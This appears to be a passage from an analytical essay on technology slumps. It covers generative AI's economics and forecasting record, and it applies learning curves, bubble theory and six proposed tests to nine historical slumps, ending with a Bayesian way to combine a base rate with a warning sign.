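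A program that fails on most projects can still save money if trying it is cheap. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 per project, running the program and checking its work costs $80, and the client pays the freelancer only when the program fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost is 80 + 0.975 × 600, or $665, which is more than hiring the freelancer every time. At 41.3%, it is about $432, a saving of 28%. The program breaks even at about 13%. With these invented prices, a company could have run a fair trial in October 2025 and correctly concluded that the program wasted money, but that conclusion could have been wrong a year later.

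Work inside a company is often less clearly defined than a freelance project, which has a clear brief and ends when the client accepts the work. Small errors also accumulate. A program that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). XCON had the same problem with its 1,000 steps. DEC paid people to correct XCON's rules, but a company can't correct a language model one rule at a time.

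AI progress was faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

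Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He had expected models to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had already solved about 41% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster expected 40% on FrontierMath, which was almost exactly right, and 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%. The large miss was on hacking problems, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasters did worse on revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that they underestimated the leading companies' combined total by about half.

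The most famous predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them by August, and only one, that a program would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The failures included the claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site picks the most famous predictions, its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Still, most readers and investors heard these predictions, and few saw the median of a survey.

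Todd's scoring is limited because it covers only one period of rapid progress, when any optimist would have scored well. Correctly forecasting a test result is also different from forecasting profits.

### Why so many company projects failed

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior managers at conferences and a review of more than 300 announced projects. Newspapers usually turned the finding into a 95% failure rate for company pilots.

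The report's own figures don't support that version. About 60% of organisations had looked into tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had reached lasting use with a measurable benefit. On those figures, a quarter of pilots succeeded. General chatbots did better: about 80% of organisations had tried them, and nearly 40% had put them to use.

Even the corrected figure is weakly supported. Five per cent of 52 organisations is fewer than three, and the researchers did not choose the 52 at random. They looked for a financial effect about six months after a pilot, which is early for a company that has to reorganise work around a new tool. The NANDA project also develops technology for the kind of software agents that the report recommends. Employees at more than 90% of the organisations used personal chatbot accounts for work, although only about 40% of the organisations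 had bought subscriptions. Any time those employees saved would be almost invisible in the organisations' financial results.

A larger survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence in 2025 covered about 1,000 businesses in North America and Europe. It found that 42% had abandoned most of their artificial intelligence projects, up from 17% a year before. The rise is harder to dismiss than the MIT figure, but the survey counts a small experiment the same as an expensive system, and a company that tries 20 cheap ideas will abandon more of them than one that tries two.

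Failure rates are a poor guide to profit when a few projects bring most of the gains. At the 2018 meeting of expert systems pioneers, Brian McCune described a military system he had built for $1 million. Five years later, he said, a senior official thanked him for saving $500 million. That is one man's recollection of his best project, but a success a tenth as large would still cover its own cost and that of 49 failures at $1 million each.

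Many of the failures also seem to have begun with the customer. BigDATAwire cites Gartner's finding that only 43% of organisations considered their data ready for artificial intelligence, and adds that fewer than half had formal policies on how employees used it. Gill found a similar pattern in expert systems, where managers' mistakes ended more projects than technical faults did. This is mildly encouraging for generative AI because companies can improve their data, although having fixable problems was not enough to save expert systems.

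Companies remained cautious in 2026. Gartner found that 17% had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Adoption could grow that much despite the cancellations, because a company that cancels one project may keep another.

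Better evidence comes from comparing workers with and without the technology. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed about 5,000 customer-service agents while their company gradually introduced an assistant based on an early language model. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour, and beginners gained most. The study covers one company and doesn't show what the gain was worth after costs, but its results make it hard to argue that the technology has no business value.

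Jobs data are a rougher check, because companies that replace people must think the technology works. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that hiring of young people into permanent jobs had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in total employment.

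However, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to artificial intelligence. Something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the Canadian decline and may explain part of the others. Together, the studies are consistent with AI changing hiring at some companies but not yet replacing workers on a large scale. They don't show whether companies profit from AI, because a company can also gain by getting more work from the same people.

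### Whether investors will be repaid

OpenAI's accounts are the pessimists' best argument. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Customers have therefore not been paying the full cost of what they use, and by that standard its 1.2 billion weekly users are still subsidised.

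Part of OpenAI's spending goes to research and training the next model, so serving today's customers could be profitable on its own. But the company can't stop this spending, because customers would leave for a rival with a better model.

Growth may also have stalled. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to establish a trend, and OpenAI may have lost some growth to competitors.

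Different ways of counting revenue add to the confusion. In September, newspapers widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The drop to $50 billion was therefore a correction, not a loss of customers. The same problem affects Todd's comparison with the superforecasters, who had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026. He counted $100 billion by July, but a stricter count of partner sales would give less.

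Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. For annual profits to equal 5% of that valuation, the company would have to earn $25 billion, half its current revenue. At a more ordinary profit margin of 20%, that would take $125 billion in revenue, two and a half times the current figure. A company that has grown so fast could reach that, but a long pause in growth would make it difficult.

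Competition could keep profits low even if sales reach that level. Symbolics had the fastest Lisp machines but lost its customers to cheaper computers that were good enough. OpenAI's customers can switch more easily, since many programs need only small changes to use another company's model. When suppliers compete on price, more of the benefit goes to the technology's users and less to the investors who funded its development.

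## Tests for telling a trough from a failure

Researchers have published several methods for predicting how a new technology will fare. None was designed for judging a slump, but each helps with part of the problem. Learning curves help estimate whether a product will get cheaper. Other work covers how long customers take to switch from an older product and why some innovations set off a share-price bubble while others don't.

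### Learning curves

A learning curve relates the cost of a product to how much of it manufacturers have made so far:

cost = *C*₀ × *x*⁻ᵇ

Here *x* is cumulative output, *C*₀ is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. If every doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2⁻ᵇ is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. Suppose a company has made a million headsets and the latest one cost $500 to make. At that rate, the two-millionth would cost $400, the four-millionth $320 and the eight-millionth $256.

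A slump delays the price cuts that might have ended it, because slow sales lengthen the time to the next doubling of total output. If the company has made 10 million headsets and sells a million a year, it needs ten years to double that total and cut the cost by another 20%. If its sales grew by 40% a year, it would need only four.

The formula goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft factories. Wright looked at how manufacturers got better at building a fixed design, and *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he did not consider improvements from new designs.

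Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then comparing it with what happened. Wright's formula did best, closely followed by a version of Moore's law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The two gave similar forecasts because output of most of the technologies grew roughly exponentially, so it made little difference whether a forecaster counted units produced or years passed.

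Even the good formulas have wide margins of error. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

The size of the margin depends on how long a record the forecaster has. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast the costs of 53 technologies up to 20 years ahead, using only six years of data each time. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error (measured on the logarithm of cost) is

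*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a year's surprise, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from surprises piling up. The second comes from getting the trend itself wrong. With five yearly changes and a 20-year forecast, the terms are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the variance comes from misjudging the trend. With 33 yearly changes, which is what Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels, the terms are 20 and 12. A technology in its first slump usually has a short record, so anyone who extends its trend for 20 years is mostly guessing.

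Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors grew with time about as their full model predicted, although at the longest range costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. That is impressive for such a simple method, but they had already removed the hardest cases, the 13 of their original 66 technologies whose costs were not clearly falling. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, after inflation, while the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Someone assessing a slump has to work out whether the technology resembles solar panels or nuclear power before the formula can help.

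The published tests also contain few slumps. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's formula on 51 products and assumed that the forecaster already knew future output. They made this assumption to isolate the errors in the formula, but in a slump people disagree mainly about future output. They also acknowledge that price can affect output, since people buy more when the price falls.

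Finally, cost may not be the obstacle, and it wasn't for 3D television. Where performance is the obstacle, a similar curve can describe how it improves, but each curve applies to only one method. BBN's phone-call recogniser made about 5% fewer errors each time its engineers doubled the training speech, but it was overtaken by neural networks, a different method with its own curve.

### What else has to be ready

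Kapoor and Adner (2016), in *Right Tech, Wrong Time*, examine why some technologies take over quickly while others need decades. They argue that it depends on whether the new technology has to wait for other things, such as charging stations for electric cars, and whether the old technology can still improve.

| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology can still improve |
|---|---|---|
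| **New technology works with what is already there** | Quick replacement: inkjet printers for dot-matrix printers | Long coexistence: hybrid and petrol cars |
| **New technology has to wait for other parts** | Slow start, then quick replacement: high-definition television | Slowest replacement: electric and petrol cars |

Engineers developed high-definition television in the 1980s, but suitable cameras, broadcasting standards and production methods took about 30 years to arrive. A new kind of light bulb, by contrast, works immediately in an existing socket. Knowledge at Wharton's *What makes emerging technologies click* uses the same difference to explain why hybrid cars led electric ones.

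People tend to forget the second question. Bar codes have hardly changed in decades, but according to *Right Tech, Wrong Time*, better computer systems kept making them more useful, first for ringing up prices and later for tracking stock in real time. That may be one reason radio-frequency tags ended up with fewer uses than their promoters expected.

A new technology can take years longer to match its rival's cost if the rival is also getting cheaper. In one of Farmer and Lafond's examples, a new technology costs three times as much as its rival and gets about 10% cheaper each year. If the rival's cost stays flat, the new technology should catch up in about 11 years. If the rival gets 4% cheaper each year, catching up takes about 18 years. If the rival also gets 10% cheaper each year, the new technology never catches up.

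Kapoor and Adner mostly discuss timing. They accept that a new technology first has to serve customers better than the old one, but their two questions don't test whether it does. By 2011, for example, 3D television sets, discs and channels were all on sale, but most owners still watched in 2D. Kapoor and Adner's underlying research covered successive generations of the machines that print circuits onto chips. A few expert companies buy those machines, so the results may not fully apply to households.

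### Bubbles and the technologies behind them

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch give good reasons not to treat a crash in share prices as proof that a technology has failed. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and included many that never had a boom, because studying booms alone can't show what causes them.

They found four things that make a bubble more likely. The first is that nobody yet knows how companies will make money from the innovation. The second is that the public can buy shares in "pure plays", which are companies whose fortunes depend on the innovation. The third is a persuasive story, often helped by a dramatic event, that gets investors to believe the same thing. The fourth is that many of the investors are novices.

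Only the first of these has much to do with the technology, and it concerns profits more than whether the technology works. Goldfarb and Kirsch found a boom and bust in radio but no speculation in insulin, although both worked and insulin saved the lives of diabetic children. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, even counting dividends, and by then RCA made most of its money from television.

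Their best example compares two cities that used the same product, Charles Brush's electric arc lamps. Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with them in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and mostly kept their shares, which hardly anyone else could buy. In London, small investors could buy shares in the companies that sold Brush's system, and they had two weeks to pay, so they could speculate with money they didn't have. London had a bubble in electric lighting shares in the spring of 1882, but Cleveland did not.

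A crash can still hurt the technology. After the London bubble burst, Parliament passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that London stayed dark into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit.

Goldfarb and Kirsch acknowledge the theory's limits. A bubble can form when few of the four factors are present, and may not form when all of them are. One chapter covers technologies that should have had a bubble and didn't. University of Maryland's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a press release, overstates the theory by claiming that the four conditions separate speculation from sensible risk "in every instance". The theory is also partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble if it came with an influx of novices and an identifiable story, so their definition partly includes two of the four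 causes. A fairer test is whether the four factors predict booms and busts of any kind.

The same distinction between shares and technology applies to artificial intelligence. Goldfarb has given it eight out of eight on the scale that he and Kirsch use. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman describes a fall in AI share prices over several weeks in the autumn. A few days earlier, in a conversation published as *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Jared Bernstein had told him that AI was "probably a bubble" but also likely to raise productivity significantly. Both can be true, and RCA's shareholders in 1929 were in much the same position.

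### Six tests

The published methods and the earlier cases suggest six questions to ask during a slump.

1. Is the bottleneck easing? The bottleneck is the one shortcoming that most limits wider use. The best evidence is a series of results on the same task in different years.
2. Does unsubsidised use grow? Look for customers who pay the full cost and keep coming back. Shipments are a poor substitute, as 3D television showed.
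3. Is outside progress likely to remove the obstacle? Smartphone parts did this for virtual reality.
4. Does a rival do the job better? The rival may be an older product or a person, and it may be improving too.
5. Must many parties move together? Ask whether the first customer would get any benefit before anyone else joined.
6. Is the claim precise enough to fail? It needs a purpose, a deadline and a clear definition of whatever it counts.

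*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, which examined the poor record of MIT's Technology Review in picking breakthroughs, offers some support for the third question. It suggests that forecasters might do better by watching standard components, such as computer chips and lasers, that improve rapidly for decades and make other products possible. Nobody has yet tested this proposal the way Nagy and colleagues tested learning curves.

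The sixth question differs from the rest because precision makes it possible to check whether a claim came true, but doesn't make the claim more likely to come true.

### Nine slumps

The table shows answers to the questions for nine slumps, based on evidence available at the time. It reverses the meaning of the fourth and fifth questions so that "yes" is encouraging in each of the first five answer columns.

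| Slump and purpose | Bottleneck easing? | Unsubsidised use growing? | Outside help likely? | No better rival? | Few parties needed? | Precise claim? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1969: dictation | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Recovered, after 28 years |
| Expert systems, 1988: routine use in large companies | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Niche survival |
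| Virtual reality, 1996: home entertainment | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Revived in 2012, then niche survival |
| Speech recognition, 2010: conversation | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Recovered, in about six years |
| 3D television, 2013: home viewing | Unclear | No | No | No | No | Yes | Failed |
| Blockchain, 2019: company records | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No | Failed, with a few niche uses |
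| Self-driving cars, 2022: city taxis | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Works in some cities, still subsidised |
| Generative AI, 2024: office work | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | Use grew; profits unsettled |
| Virtual reality, 2026: home entertainment | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |

Some of these answers are debatable. In 1969 nobody ran common tests of speech recognisers, so there was no good way to tell whether they were improving, but computers were clearly getting faster. In 2019 the obstacle for business blockchains was getting rivals to join, and the evidence on that was mixed. Two large carriers had just agreed to join TradeLens, while others were forming GSBN.

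For self-driving cars, the "yes" under bottleneck rests on Waymo's driverless service in Phoenix.

It was unclear in 2024 how much outside help generative AI had, because chips were improving partly to meet demand from AI companies themselves. If investors had lost interest in those companies, some of that progress would have stopped. For virtual reality in 2026, outside help is only partial, because makers of smart glasses also want lighter displays but have no reason to cure motion sickness.

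The tests worked best on 3D television and blockchain, where almost every answer was discouraging. Neither had a fault for engineers to fix, and progress in other fields was unlikely to make people want them.

### Where the tests went wrong

The worst miss is speech recognition in 2010. The first test is whether the bottleneck is easing, and it wasn't, because the established method had little room left to improve. Someone who relied on this test would have given up about a year before researchers showed that neural networks could transcribe phone calls well.

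The test failed because it measured progress in one method, but another method could also attempt the task that was the bottleneck. An obvious fix is to check whether any serious alternative is improving, as the Toronto neural network was in 2010. That network is easy to pick out in hindsight, but many earlier ideas had looked just as promising and failed. Anyone who counted all of them as hopeful signs would almost never conclude that a technology had failed.

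The test of unsubsidised use also did badly, even though use is the most direct evidence that a technology is worth having. Customers weren't paying the full cost of speech recognition in 1969 or self-driving cars in 2022, and both technologies recovered. Nor were they covering the full cost of generative AI in 2024, when OpenAI was losing money on a product whose audience was about to grow sixfold. Customers who pay the full cost are strong evidence that at least a niche will last, as call centres and hospitals were for speech recognition in 2010, but their absence is weak evidence of failure because companies can't sell a technology that doesn't work yet.

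The rival test also gave the wrong result for self-driving cars. In 2022 human drivers were cheaper and could go anywhere. Passengers later paid more for a Waymo than for an Uber, so some evidently wanted something the comparison had left out, such as privacy or a smoother ride.

Speech recognition in 1969 and virtual reality in 1996 have the same answers in all six columns, so the tests could not have told them apart. Yet speech recognition is now an ordinary feature of phones, while virtual reality is a hobby with some professional uses. The tests also don't help much with timing. Likely outside help took 28 years to produce consumer dictation and 16 to produce a tolerable headset, so an investor with a ten-year fund would have lost money on both.

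The answers also depend on which shortcoming people think is holding the technology back. In 2013, someone who thought the problem with 3D television was expensive, heavy glasses would have answered "yes" and expected a recovery, because polarised glasses were cheap and light. Someone who thought the problem was having to wear glasses at all would have answered "no". The BBC's viewing figures supported the second view but didn't prove it.

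### Why the table flatters the tests

Tests chosen after seeing the cases will fit those cases too well. Seven of the nine slumps have a settled result, and the third test, whether outside help is likely, classifies those seven correctly except for virtual reality in 1996. But the test was included because smartphone parts revived virtual reality and faster chips helped speech recognition, so it should fit these cases well.

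Such a fit is weak evidence that a test works. A test that gave its answers by tossing a coin would have an 8 in 128 chance, or about 6%, of matching at least six of seven results. Someone who tries ten such tests has a 48% chance of finding at least one that does this well. People who write about technology have considered far more than ten possible signs, and readers mostly hear about those that fit.

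The cases are not independent either. Speech recognition after 2010 and self-driving cars both benefited from neural networks running on graphics chips, so the table partly counts the same lucky development twice. Every recovery in the table also involved electronics. Test three might be much less reliable for hydrogen cars or nuclear power, where fewer components get cheaper every year without the field paying for the research.

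Nagy and colleagues ran into the same danger. One of the six formulas they tested, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined the effects of time and output. It fitted past costs well but made such large and erratic forecast errors that they dropped it from the final comparison. A formula with more adjustable parts can fit the random variation in past data more closely, but that variation doesn't repeat. Six tests, each with three possible answers, are more than flexible enough to fit nine slumps in the same way.

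Goldfarb and Kirsch handled the problem better by developing their theory on 58 innovations and then applying it unchanged to 30 newer ones, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. The check is still imperfect, because they already knew what had happened to internet shares when they scored the internet.

Researchers could test the six questions on every technology in the trough on Gartner's charts from 2010 to 2015. They would answer all six using only documents from the year of the chart, with names removed where possible, before anyone looked up how the technologies turned out. Comparing the answers with the outcomes for perhaps 50 technologies would show which questions predicted anything. Until somebody does this, the questions are useful mainly as a list of things to look up.

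### Combining a base rate with a sign

Even a good sign has to be weighed against how often technologies recover in general. Suppose the base rate for technologies in a trough is 40%, which is uncertain, and some encouraging sign is three times as common among technologies that recover as among those that don't. This ratio is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for any of the six tests.

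Suppose 40 of 100 technologies in a trough will recover. The sign appears in 60% of those 40, or 24, and in 20% of the other 60, or 12. So 36 technologies have the sign, and 24 of them (67%) will recover.

The calculation is quicker with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The starting odds are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Multiplying by three gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

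| Base rate | Chance of recovery if the sign is twice as common among recoverers | If three times | If five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 56% | 68% |
| 40% | 57% | 67% | 77% |
| 60% | 75% | 82% | 88% |

The uncertainty about the base rate matters as much as the uncertainty about the sign. Given the same news, a cautious person who starts from a 30% chance of recovery and thinks the sign is twice as common among technologies that recover as among those that fail ends up just under 50%. An optimist who starts from 60% and thinks the sign is five times as common ends up at 88%.

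The table of slumps has only seven settled cases, far too few to give a reliable ratio for this test. Outside help was likely in all three cases that recovered and in one of the four that didn't, which gives a ratio of four. If it had been likely in just one more of those four, the ratio would be two. The way the test was chosen is a further reason not to rely on the ratio.

The effect of not finding a sign has to be calculated separately. In the example, 64 technologies lack the sign and 16 of them recover, so its absence lowers the chance of recovery from 40% to 25%. If the sign were rarer, appearing in 15% of the technologies that recover and 5% of the others, the ratio would still be three, and finding the sign would still raise the chance to 67%. But 91 technologies would lack it and 34 of those would recover, so its absence would lower the chance only from 40% to 37%. Unsubsidised use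 in the middle of a slump is probably a sign of this rarer kind, which would explain why it was so often missing before a recovery.

Several signs can be combined by multiplying the odds by each sign's ratio, but only if the signs are independent. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of three, would raise the odds from 2/3 to 6, or a probability of 86%. Often, though, two signs reflect the same development. If the bottleneck is easing because chips are faster, outside progress and the easing bottleneck should count as one sign, and the probability stays near 67%.

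A technology with a 67% chance of recovery can still be a bad investment. Suppose recovery takes 15 years and the shares are worthless if it never comes. To match, on average, an investment that reliably earns 8% a year, the shares would have to be worth about 4.7 times their purchase price at recovery (1.08¹⁵ / 0.67). A customer deciding whether to try the product again next year doesn't need such a return and can wait to see whether it works.
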